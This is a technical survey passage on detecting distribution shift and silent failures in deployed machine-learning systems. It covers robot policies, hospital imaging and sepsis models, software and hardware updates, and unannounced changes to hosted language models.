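Natural randomness can also cause false alarms. Suppose the cart crosses loose gravel, where the real standard deviation of its speed gain is 8 cm/s. A model that assumes σ = 2 everywhere will have an average surprise of 9.6 there, although nothing has changed. A model that has learned the larger σ avoids the false alarm but is less sensitive, so the friction on day 2 would add only 0.125 to its average surprise instead of 2.

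A monitor cannot detect a change in a place that the system never visits, and it can wrongly flag an ordinary place that the system rarely visited in training. Zollicoffer and colleagues demonstrated such false alarms in a small maze, where they disabled the goal and counted a detection as correct only if it involved the fake goal. Accuracy was 49 per cent because the monitor also flagged views of an open door that the agent had seldom seen. Training the agent from both sides of the door raised accuracy to 91 per cent. Evidence of a change may also be visible only briefly. In *NovelCraft* (2022), a collection of scenes for testing novelty detection, only a few images from each altered run show the new object.

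A predictor that keeps learning can hide a slow change, just as a moving reference can. Suppose the predictor moves its expected speed gain 5 per cent of the way towards the latest reading at every step, while friction lowers the true gain by 0.01 cm/s per step. The expectation then lags the true gain by a constant 0.2 cm/s, which adds about 0.005 to the average surprise. After 1,000 steps the cart has lost half its acceleration without triggering an alarm.

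### Activations inside robot policies

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which build on a language model, take in camera images and output movements. A monitor can read the model's activations, the numbers computed between input and output, without predicting the next image.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) passes the training data through the network and records the mean μ and covariance Σ of its last-layer activations f. For each new observation, it calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance, (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ). This measures distance from the mean relative to the activations' usual variation, including how they vary together. For two activations with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the squared distance is 4.2 if both equal 2, but 80 if one equals 2 and the other −2, because they normally rise and fall together.

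The researchers tested the method on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each policy. It separated failures from successes perfectly on a kitchen task with the model X-VLA, but did much worse on a cup task with π0.5. They therefore added a second signal, which compares the robot's new plan with the unused part of its previous one.

A classifier with a high AUROC can still issue frequent warnings when the images have not changed. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, June 2026) reports that covering part of the camera image seen by OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter robot model, cut its success rate from 57 to 17 per cent. A simple classifier trained on activations from one language-model layer distinguished steps shortly before a failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972, in a test that reused the tasks and starting positions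 from training. The classifier issued 3.3 warnings per run on unaltered images, and its AUROC fell to 0.689 when the camera image jittered instead of being partly covered.

*ActProbe* (2026) suggests that transfer is poor because activations mix the appearance of the scene with the robot's behaviour. A new table or object can then look like a coming failure.

### Measured and assumed lead times

Mittag et al. and Zollicoffer et al. measured the delay from a change to an alarm and found that detection can be fast. They did not measure when the score first fell, so their results don't show how much advance warning the alarm gave, if any.

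Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, came closer in November with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They had a Gemini model mark when the mistake became apparent in each failed run, then counted only alarms raised by that moment. Their score is the average share of failures caught in time across false alarm rates up to 40 per cent, so random guessing would score at most 20. On skills absent from training, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 71 to 16, while their trained classifier fell from 68 to 39. The score shows whether an alarm came in time, but not how many seconds were left to act.

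Some apparent early warnings only reflect the length of the run. Experimenters often stop a run when the robot succeeds but let a failing one continue to the time limit, so an alarm that goes off after a fixed number of steps will catch mostly failures. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested such an alarm on a block-pushing task in *EgoOddball*. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes, was 0.97, compared with 0.71 for a published failure detector. In 816 new runs with GR00T N1.7, changing only the stopping rule raised the alarm's balanced accuracy from 0.50 to 0.97.

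Li and colleagues also tested whether surprise from an ensemble of five networks could predict eventual failure. It raised AUROC by 0.01 over a baseline that used the task, the elapsed time and the robot's motion. This was half the improvement they had set as worthwhile. They conclude that nobody has yet established a useful warning before failure begins in these tests.

A short lead time can still be useful if the robot can respond automatically. *PREFAIL* (2026) describes a robot that lifts and places objects and slows down as its predicted risk of failure rises. In one demonstration it completed the task in 1.3 seconds, 0.1 seconds longer than the normal cycle. Avoiding the failure by moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

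## Changes in patients and equipment that accuracy tracking did not show

A hospital may wait three years to learn that a breast-cancer screen missed a tumour, whereas a robot's sensors record the result of a movement almost at once. But hospitals keep dated records of their patients, machines and diagnoses, so researchers can later check which measurements changed when conditions did.

### COVID-19 in an archive of chest X-rays

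Kore and colleagues saw a classifier's performance score stay level as COVID-19 arrived. They used X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The archive holds 239,235 images of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020. They fine-tuned the classifier on 10,000 of the hospital's X-rays to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia, and tested it on others.

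The pandemic changed the X-rays in two ways. Hazy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, rapidly became more common from March 2020, and fewer people came to hospital with other illnesses. Radiologists could plainly see both changes, but the classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed.

The researchers also ran a detector that needs no labels. It joined an autoencoder's 512-number code for each image to the classifier's 14 output probabilities, then used MMD to compare 500 recent images with 500 older ones. The two groups came from 30-day periods with a 30-day gap between them. The detector raised an alarm after COVID-19 arrived and another after the first wave ended, both with a delay. The second alarm makes sense because the reference group also moved forward in time and by then probably contained X-rays from the pandemic. Part of the delay comes from the design,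 since a 30-day window fills slowly with the new kind of patient. Early in the pandemic, so few people came for X-rays that the researchers had to lengthen some windows to find 500 images.

To learn which changes such a detector can catch, the researchers replaced between 5 and 50 per cent of a sample of 4,000 X-rays with images from a single group of patients. The detector caught a 5 per cent replacement with patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed 30 per cent for patients over 65. The groups' original sizes explain some of this difference. Young adults made up 6 per cent of patients, so a 5 per cent replacement nearly doubles their share, to 10.7 per cent. The over-65s already made up 62 per cent, so a 30 per cent replacement raises their share only to 73.4 per cent. But group size can't explain everything, because the detector was better at catching extra inpatients (57 per cent of patients)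 than extra outpatients (19 per cent). The researchers could not explain this. They worry that a hospital using such a detector would protect some groups of patients better than others.

Sample size mattered as much as the type of change. When the researchers added male patients to samples of 4,000 images, the p-value fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40 per cent of the images. With samples of 500, it never fell below 0.1. A large radiology provider can collect 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one needs months. Windows of 500 images had been enough to detect the change during COVID-19, presumably because the disease and the missing patients changed the images together.

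AUROC also stayed fairly level in most of these simulations, partly because a fall in the score for one finding has little effect on an average over 14. When the researchers increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged scores changed by less than 3 per cent, while the F1 scores of individual findings were more likely to reveal the shift. But individual scores are very noisy, so a team that tracks all 14 will see many changes that are only noise.

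The study doesn't show that missing the shift harmed anyone. Measured performance did not fall, and the classifier may have stayed accurate, since it can correctly mark a lung opacity whatever disease caused it. But the labels used to measure performance came from software that extracts findings from radiologists' written reports, and a new disease may change how radiologists write. Any resulting errors in the labels could hide the classifier's mistakes.

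Kore and colleagues still favour the alarm. Where labels are slow or expensive, it gives a hospital a reason to pay for a new round of labelling. It can also reveal that the patients a hospital checks no longer match the patients it treats. In their example, a hospital tolerates 10 per cent false alerts and checks 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month, matching its patient population. Seven of the men's alerts and two of the women's are false, or 9 per cent in all. If women later make up 90 per cent of patients but the hospital keeps checking the same mix, it will still measure 9 per cent, while the true rate will be about 19 per cent. (The paper prints 9.8 and 23 per cent, which don't follow from its own counts.) The researchers concede that where labels are prompt and perfect, the alarm improves understanding but doesn't make the system safer.

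### A breast-screening threshold set on older images

In breast screening, a shift can cause many more healthy women to be sent for further tests without changing AUROC. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google program that scores mammograms and recommends recalling women whose scores pass a threshold. They first ran it on past mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), mostly from 2015 and 2016. The program caught 54.1 per cent of cancers (its sensitivity), compared with 43.7 per cent for the first human reader. Both figures look low because the total includes cancers found up to 39 months later. The program correctly cleared 94.3 per cent of women without cancer (its specificity), compared with 95.2 per cent for the reader.

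The researchers then ran the program at 12 sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024. It scored mammograms from 9,266 women as the images arrived but did not affect the women's care. The researchers had used the older data to choose a separate threshold for each of the two screening services. After about two weeks they reviewed the recall rate, because the women's diagnoses were not yet available. They wanted the program's recall rate to be at most two percentage points higher than the first reader's.

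| Share of women recalled (%) | Program, first threshold | First reader, same period | Program, new threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Service 2 | 12.3 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |

The program exceeded the first reader's rate by 7.5 points at one service and 7.0 at the other. Raising the threshold reduced the gap to exactly the two-point limit at the first service, but only to 5.3 points at the second. The AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms. The program still ranked women with cancer above the others, but many more healthy women now scored above the threshold.

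Detecting this change required no diagnoses. Suppose the normal recall rate is 6 per cent and a team raises an alarm at 28 or more recalls among 300 women. If the recalls are independent, this rule gives a false alarm about 1.5 per cent of the time and detects a rise to 12 per cent about 94 per cent of the time. Even the smaller service screened more than 300 women a week on average. Real recall rates varied considerably from week to week, so a working rule would need a wider margin. Missed cancers would have been far too few to track on this timescale, since the whole London trial included only 73 cancers found at screening.

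Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to the roughly eight years between the data used to set the thresholds and the trial. In that time the services introduced new machines, and human readers became more specific, especially at the second service. The mix of cases also varied during the trial, with more cancers in the second period than in the first.

The effect of the machines was already visible in the older data. The program recalled 10.9 per cent of the 4,692 women imaged on the newer Hologic Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3 per cent of the 77,840 imaged on the older Hologic Lorad Selenia. If the researchers had compared recall rates by machine before the trial, they could have seen that the thresholds would be too low wherever the newer machine was common. Because the trial was silent, the excess recalls did not affect patients' care. In routine use, they would have added work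 for the doctors who settle disagreements between readers and led to needless tests for some of the women.

### New scanners and new image software

Setting a threshold for each type of machine only partly solves the problem. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that using separate thresholds for three devices reduced the number of mammograms flagged by an AI program by nearly a third. The program would still have sent at least twice as many cases to the radiologists' joint discussions as current practice does.

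A machine can also change without being replaced. After mammography machines received new software, a commercial breast-screening AI program would have recalled roughly three times as many women, although the program itself had not changed. The human readers' recall rate stayed about the same. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, cites this case as one where the program needed a new threshold, but wrongly describes the change as an update to the AI tool.

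*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) reproduced this kind of failure under controlled conditions. The researchers trained a breast-cancer classifier on images from Hologic machines and set its threshold on Hologic images so that sensitivity equalled specificity. On images from three other manufacturers, the AUROC held up but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted. The worst case was a set of Hungarian images from IMS Giotto machines, where sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.30 (random guessing gives 1.00). In another test, they sharpened the Hologic images to imitate a software update, and the balance changed suddenly.

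They propose a correction that matches the ranks of scores and needs no diagnoses. If 6 per cent of the old scores exceed the threshold of 0.5 and 6 per cent of scores on a new machine exceed 0.7, the method converts a new score of 0.7 into 0.5. It adjusts the scores at every other rank in the same way. On the Giotto images, this raised the sum of sensitivity and specificity from 1.30 to 1.65. Mammograms from about 250 women on the new machine were enough to fit the correction. It can't improve the AUROC because it keeps the scores in the same order.

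The correction assumes that cancer is about as common among women in the new data as in the old. If a service began to invite women at higher risk, more of them would have high scores because more of them would have cancer. Rank matching would still recall 6 per cent, and some of the additional cancers would fall below the threshold. This is an example of the difficulty of telling label shift from covariate shift. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise against automatic correction when nobody knows what caused the shift. They suggest waiting a few days after detecting a shift before correcting it, so that a person can look for other causes.

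Accuracy tracking can reveal a shift before it affects patients if a hospital runs the model silently first and has the diagnoses to check it. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in young children whose performance fell sharply in its first silent run. The children averaged 35 weeks old, compared with 61 weeks in the training data, and more of them had an obstruction on the right side. The images also looked different, even after the same preparation. Adding age and side to the model improved its AUROC only slightly.

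### The sepsis alert at Michigan

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a program that warned staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital software, had developed the program, and many hospitals used it. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and caused spurious alerts. They say the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed, which would make this a concept shift. Many of the new patients presumably had a fever from the virus rather than from bacterial sepsis.

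Nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused the program three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). Wong and colleagues then counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They allowed at most one alert per patient per day and lined up the records by the date of the first COVID-19 case. Each row of the table gives daily figures for the week beginning on that day.

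| Days from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9 |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9 |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11 |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15 |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21 |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23 |

In the week beginning on day 14, the number of alerts was only 9 per cent higher than three weeks before the first case, a rise that a busy hospital could easily overlook. But the share of patients with an alert had already risen by more than half, because the hospitals had fewer patients. Staff tracking that share might have noticed the change a week or so before Michigan paused the program, though the figures for one hospital would be noisier than these totals.

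These counts don't establish that the alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a higher share of alerts could have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure the program's accuracy. They point out that even correct alerts can disrupt care when a hospital is short of staff, and that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. The alerts could do harm by being wrong or by being too numerous for the nurses to handle, and the counts show only the problem of numbers.

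### Monitoring in practice

Brady and colleagues recommend that hospitals re-evaluate every AI program at least once a year, using recent local cases. A yearly check is slow compared with the changes described above, since the share of patients with a sepsis alert more than doubled within a month and the London thresholds were wrong from the first day. The societies therefore also advise hospitals to re-evaluate a program whenever they notice a change that often causes trouble, such as a different scanner, imaging protocol or patient population. Finlayson and colleagues propose that the hospital's IT department report any change to systems that supply a model with data, and that doctors and nurses be asked to report changes in their own practice.

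The joint statement also suggests running a fixed set of stored cases through the program at regular intervals. This can reveal a change in the program but not a new scanner or a new kind of patient, because the stored images never change. To detect those, a hospital can compare the program's findings on current images with the radiologists' reports and break down the results by machine. In the societies' hypothetical example, a program that detects bleeding in the brain gets worse on just one CT scanner after that scanner's software is upgraded. The societies also recommend counting the scans that the program fails to process, and deciding in advance whom to notify of a problem and how to work while someone investigates it. In January 2024 they knew of no specific rule requiring manufacturers to monitor performance over time, and they expected that most hospitals could not afford to build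 continuous monitoring themselves.

In a study published in September 2026, Luis and colleagues tested FAMOS, an external monitoring service, at two British hospital trusts. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind FAMOS. They ran two commercial chest X-ray programs on past images to simulate live use. FAMOS processes the images inside each hospital and shares only summary figures. It tracks the images, the programs' findings and how often human readers agree with those findings.

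FAMOS used features from a neural network to measure how far each image was from the average. It flagged 78 of 898 X-rays at the first trust, and about 90 per cent of those had quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. The flags are useful for quality control, but they are weak evidence of drift because the researchers set the limit near the 90th percentile of the same images' distances. That limit would have flagged nearly a tenth of the images even if nothing had changed.

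FAMOS tracked the programs' findings with a CUSUM chart that adjusts for each patient's age and sex and tests for a doubling of the odds of a positive finding. If a patient's expected chance of a finding is 10 per cent, a positive result adds 0.60 to the sum and a negative one subtracts 0.10. At an expected chance of 50 per cent, a positive result adds only 0.29 and a negative one subtracts 0.41. An influx of older patients therefore shouldn't set off an alarm just because older people have more findings. A second chart tests for a halving of the odds.

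The charts signalled a change in three findings for one program and in one finding for the other. Each chart had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, with no correction for the number of charts, so 40 charts would produce two false alarms on average. The study had no confirmed diagnoses and no change of known date to test against, so it can't show whether the four signals were right or how quickly FAMOS would detect a real shift.

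The third measurement is relevant to the advice to compare a program with radiologists' reports. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the programs' results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed at about 72 per cent at the first trust. At the second, it rose from about 70 to 83 per cent according to the researchers' statistical model, although no individual reader's chart crossed its limit. The readers may have learned when the program was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. If they stopped checking carefully, agreement could rise while the program got worse, and a hospital that used agreement to measure accuracy would see an improvement.

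The results for images and findings cover only the first trust because the platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days and the researchers extracted the second trust's data too late. They recommend longer storage and automatic extraction. Many diagnoses take much longer than 30 days, so a hospital that kept this setting would no longer have the raw data it needed to check its monitor when the outcomes arrived.

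## Checking libraries, data feeds and hardware when they are updated

An update that looks harmless can make a model's answers wrong without causing a crash, because the model calculates with any valid numbers it receives. An operator that installs its own libraries and servers can test each update on stored cases first, but a hospital can seldom test new scanner software before it reaches patients.

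*6 Little-Known Challenges After Deploying Machine Learning* (Yan, 2020) describes a website team that changes the codes "male" and "female" to "Male" and "Female". The software that turns categories into numbers doesn't recognise the new codes and records them as missing. The model accepts missing values, so it keeps running, but its recommendations get worse.

A changed default can have a larger effect. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The same code trained a classifier with 5 per cent accuracy under version 0.21 and 82 per cent under version 0.22, because the default value of one setting had changed. This change happened to help. Because the setting is used in training, a team might not see the effect of such a change until it next retrains the model, months after the update.

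Image preparation causes similar problems. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026), the same trained models measured the same ultrasound images with an average error of 49.5 mm when the images were stretched to the required shape, and 16.6 mm when they kept their proportions and were padded at the edges. The measurements from stretched images were always too small. *SysNoise* (2023) found that three common libraries decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixels, and that accuracy fell when a deployed model used a different library from the one used in training.

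### Silent bugs in frameworks

A silent bug is a software fault that produces wrong results without a crash or an error message. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) read 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, the main programming interface of Google's TensorFlow library. They kept 77 silent bugs that people had reproduced and developers had fixed. About 30 per cent caused wrong calculations, while 20 per cent only displayed misleading messages. In one case, a tiny classifier scored 100 per cent after training but 50 per cent, no better than guessing, after the user saved and reloaded it.

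In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied PyTorch's compiler, which rewrites models into faster code. They sorted 2,542 closed reports from a two-year period by hand and kept 116 confirmed bugs that made compiled models give wrong outputs. Five existing automatic testing tools together detected only 34 per cent of the bugs in a benchmark built from these cases. The researchers then used a language model to alter existing tests to resemble the conditions behind past bugs. This exposed 23 new bugs, 14 of which PyTorch's developers marked as high priority.

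The programs that serve language models have the same problem. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 silent errors from bug reports about two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, in *Ekka*. One error cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a standard benchmark by nearly 30 per cent. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they traced it to a mistake in the way vLLM limited how far back in the text the model could look. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined bugs in five such programs and found that more than 35 per cent caused no crash.

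All these studies start from reports by people who noticed something wrong, so they can't show how many silent bugs go unnoticed, and they probably over-represent the large ones.

### Pinning and recorded builds

Pinning means fixing the exact version of every library, including the libraries that other libraries need, so that none of them changes until the team decides to update it. Exact versions are necessary because version numbers are a poor guide to what an update will break. By convention, developers raise the first number when an update contains incompatible changes, but *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* reports that they violate this convention too often for users to rely on it.

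A pinned library keeps its existing bugs and doesn't get security fixes, so the team eventually has to update it. Pinning also doesn't cover data feeds or a model reached only through an API. Even the same software with the same model weights can give different answers. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) ran prompts through one version of vLLM one at a time and then in batches of 50, as a busy server would. The most likely first word of the answer changed for 1 per cent of prompts.

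They recommend that each time a new version goes live, the team record a digital fingerprint of the weights, serving software and acceptance limits, along with the driver versions and hardware type. If answers get worse later, the team can look up what changed. The record narrows the search less when many things change together. Vashishtha, who manages software releases for a fleet of AI machines, writes in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (2026) that a typical release there changes most of the firmware, drivers and other components at once. To find which one caused a fault, engineers would have to swap them one at a time.

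### Declaring what the data should look like

A team can't pin future data, but it can write a schema for what the data should look like and check each batch before it reaches the model. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues at Google argued for this in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), on the grounds that data deserve as much care as the algorithm. The schema lists each field with its type, range and allowed values. The online shop's schema might look like this.

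| Field | Rule | Change it catches | Change it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Number from 0.01 to 5,000 euros | 80 euros sent as 8,000 cents | 12 euros sent as 1,200 cents |
| Card type | "credit" or "debit" | "Credit" with a capital letter | "debit" now includes prepaid cards |
| Country | Never missing | A failed join that leaves blanks | A failed join that fills in the home country |

The rule on amounts misses the switch to cents for payments of up to 50 euros. A rule that each bank's median payment must lie between 10 and 100 euros would catch the switch as soon as a bank had converted all its payments. Changes in what a field means are harder to catch. Yan describes a hospital field that held the doctor's estimate of how long a patient would stay, until someone began to overwrite it with the actual length of stay. Both are plausible numbers of days, so a rule on type and range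 accepts both.

According to *PrismaDV* (2026), engineers often write the rules one column at a time, so in tables with hundreds of columns the checks usually cover only some. Software can suggest rules from past data, but *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) reports that the suggestions tend to be either so strict that they raise false alarms or so general that they miss errors. The method in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) improved precision, the share of alarms that are correct, by a factor of 2.1 on average over an earlier method at a large technology company. PrismaDV instead reads the code of each program that uses the data, which helps because a blank field that one program safely skips can cause errors in another that counts it as zero.

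### Running the old and new versions on the same inputs

Differential testing sends the same inputs through the old and new versions of a component and compares the outputs. It needs no labels, but it needs a tolerance for small differences, because two correct programs rarely give identical results. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, cannot represent 257, so it rounds 256 + 1 to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first and then adding the result to 256 gives 258.

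Wu and Xu measured such variation in June 2026 by running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, with the same weights in nine software configurations on 500 questions. For the first token (word or word fragment) of each answer, they compared the logits, the scores the model gives to all possible tokens. The table shows the 95th percentile, across questions, of the largest change in any logit, and how often the top-scoring token changed.

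| What changed | Largest logit change | Top token changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers to FP16, a more precise 16-bit format | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 32-bit numbers to BF16 | 0.39 | 1.8 |
| Serving program, both in BF16 | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| Single prompts to batches of 50, in BF16 | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| BF16 weights to 8-bit weights | 1.50 | 3.6 |
| Way of computing attention, in BF16 | 4.73 | 8.0 |

Suppose a team serves this model in BF16 and wants to install a new version of the serving program. Batch sizes already vary with traffic, so a value of 0.41 is normal. A tolerance of 0.3 would reject an update that only changed how requests were batched. The team therefore sets the tolerance at 0.5, which would still catch an accidental switch to 8-bit weights.

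Suppose the new version has a fault that adds 0.3 to the logit of the token that begins a refusal, on every question. A single logit normally varies by only about 0.05, since the largest change among all 152,064 is 0.41. The faulty logit therefore changes by about 0.2 to 0.4, and the update passes. But on questions where the model was equally likely to refuse or answer, it now refuses 57 per cent of the time. Averaging each logit's change over all 500 questions would expose the fault, because the random variation would mostly cancel out, leaving the constant 0.3.

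An overall limit on changed tokens can also miss a problem concentrated in one group of questions. In one BF16 configuration, the top token changed on nine questions, or 1.8 per cent. All nine were among the 39 questions on which the two highest logits were less than 0.25 apart, so 23 per cent of that group changed. Wu and Xu recommend separate limits for such groups. Their experiment covers only the first token, but in a full answer one changed token can alter everything after it.

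The right tolerance also differs from one part of a network to another. *QUADS* (2026) compared a training program and a serving program, both in BF16, and found consistently larger differences in some parts of the network than in others. Gu and colleagues account for this by dividing the new program's error in each component by the ordinary rounding error, which they measure by running a trusted program in both low and full precision. If rounding changes a layer's output by 0.20, an error of 0.24 in the new program gives an unremarkable ratio of 1.2, while an error of 3 gives a ratio of 15. Their tool looks for the first component where the ratio rises and stays high. On a benchmark of real errors, its first diagnosis was right 80 per cent of the time, and each case cost about $30.

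A differential test finds nothing if both versions share the same fault. If their results differ, the test doesn't show which version is wrong, so an update that fixes a bug will also fail. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that no universal rule can identify the faulty version, since the correct result depends on what each function is for.

Numerical tolerances help little when the update is a new model, because nearly every output changes. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that identify the questions an old version got right and a new one gets wrong. One signal, the change in an answer's likelihood, scored 0.80 on programming problems when Qwen2.5 replaced Qwen2, but only 0.59, close to guessing, when Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5. A team replacing a model therefore still needs test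 questions with known answers.

### Training and serving software

Two programs in use at the same time can also differ, as old and new versions do. In reinforcement learning, a fast serving program usually generates a language model's answers, and a separate training program computes the updates as if both ran the same model. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) warns that rounding differences between the two programs can destabilise training or make performance collapse. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that the mismatch was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16, and that in BF16 it grew with the length of the answer.

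*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes a differential test of the training and serving programs, run before a model was fine-tuned. The test found two operations that the programs handled differently, one of them a rounding step when the serving program stores intermediate results. The training program was changed to match, because otherwise part of the training would have gone into compensating for rounding.

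### Shadow running and staged rollout

Stored test cases don't capture every feature of live traffic, such as its mix of long and short requests. In shadow running, the operator copies live requests to the new version and records its outputs, while users still receive the old version's answers. The London breast-screening trial similarly scored mammograms without affecting anyone's care. A shadow run can't show what people or other programs would have done with the new answers. For example, an agent in shadow mode can't book a real flight, so the operator doesn't learn how it would have handled the airline's reply.

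In a staged rollout, the operator gives the new version a small share of live traffic, called a canary, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. The canary is poor at finding rare faults. If it receives 1 per cent of 100,000 daily requests, it handles 1,000 a day. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 then has about a 10 per cent chance of occurring at least once on the first day, and about a 50 per cent chance within a week.

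Some faults appear only when hundreds of chips exchange data under full load, or after hours of work. Vashishtha's team therefore runs each release on dedicated test machines for a few days before deploying it to the first live zone. One firmware update that lowered each accelerator's power limit passed every component test, but a standard training benchmark ran 5 per cent slower on the whole system. The team also switches test machines to the new release and back 20 times over four days, because an old version of one component may not work with a newer version of another.

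During one rollout, the automation stopped after six days because too many machines in one zone had restarted uncleanly. Those machines had hung hours before the update reached them, and the restart only revealed the problem. The team changed the check to exclude machines that were already unhealthy.

Comparing each machine's state before and after an update separates failures that occur during the update from earlier ones. Suppose 30 of a zone's 1,000 machines have already hung, three more fail during the update, and the rollout stops if more than 2 per cent fail. A check that looks only at the state afterwards counts 33 failures, or 3.3 per cent, and stops the rollout. The before-and-after comparison counts three failures among the 970 machines that were healthy, or 0.3 per cent, and lets it continue. It can also find damage that a fleet-wide limit misses. If the limit for a task is 120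 milliseconds, a machine that the update slows by 15 per cent, from 100 to 115 milliseconds, still passes.

### Processors that miscalculate

Comparing a machine's results before and after an update will not reveal a fault that produces the same wrong results both times. Finding such a fault requires checking the results against known correct answers. Hardware faults that return a wrong value without any error signal are called silent data corruption. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices, which would mean about 16 in a training cluster of 16,000.

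Meta tests its machines during maintenance, such as firmware upgrades, and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. A fault that begins just after a test could corrupt results for up to two months. Shorter tests that run alongside normal work cover the fleet within days. A third method uses patterns in software errors to identify processor cores that may be faulty. Meta says it outperforms the test-based methods by 41 per cent.

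Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, so healthy machines gave exactly the same results and any difference could be treated as an error. When they trained models from scratch, the training error curves looked identical on faulty and healthy machines, but the model weights drifted apart.

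The drift was usually harmless. When used to fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions, most faulty machines produced about the same accuracy as the healthy one, and the answers differed no more than they did after reshuffling the training data. But on one question set, training error on one faulty machine spiked late in the run and the resulting model scored zero, compared with 91 per cent for the healthy machine's model. Some of the 15 machines passed their tests at first and began to fail only after use in training, so a single test at installation is not enough.

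Rounding makes it difficult to check arithmetic as it happens. A common method compares the sum of a calculation's outputs with the same total computed another way. If there are 4,096 outputs between 1 and 2, each stored in BF16, rounding alone typically moves the sum by about 0.14. The test therefore has to allow a difference of about 0.4, so a single value that is wrong by 0.3 passes. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle to using such checks in training. Ma and colleagues found the checks unreliable on their faulty machines, and suggest having a spare machine repeat part of the work at each step and comparing the results.

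The size of an error also does not reliably predict its harm. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. A team that tests its defences by flipping one bit at a time would miss most of the error patterns that real faults are likely to produce. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million hours of simulator time to inject faults into a graphics processor's circuits, and found that most of the resulting bit errors changed more than one bit.

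## Probing a hosted language model for unannounced changes

An operator can test its own processors against known correct answers, but a team that rents a language model through an API (an interface for sending requests to another company's computers) cannot examine the processors, the software or the model's weights. It can only send requests, read the answers and trust that they came from the model named on the bill.

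### Model names that customers cannot verify

Most providers offer dated model names, which work much like pinned library versions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and APIs of nine model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offered versioned names, and five documented a fixed snapshot that customers could request. None gave outsiders a way to check that the system answering their requests was the one the developer had evaluated. Undated names provide even less assurance. For example, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months.

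Even a fixed snapshot covers only part of what a customer receives. A provider can change the system prompt, a safety filter or the rule that routes requests between models without changing the weights. The host matters too, since Microsoft's Azure service by default runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. Better guarantees are technically possible. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, and customers can still request old versions by that code.

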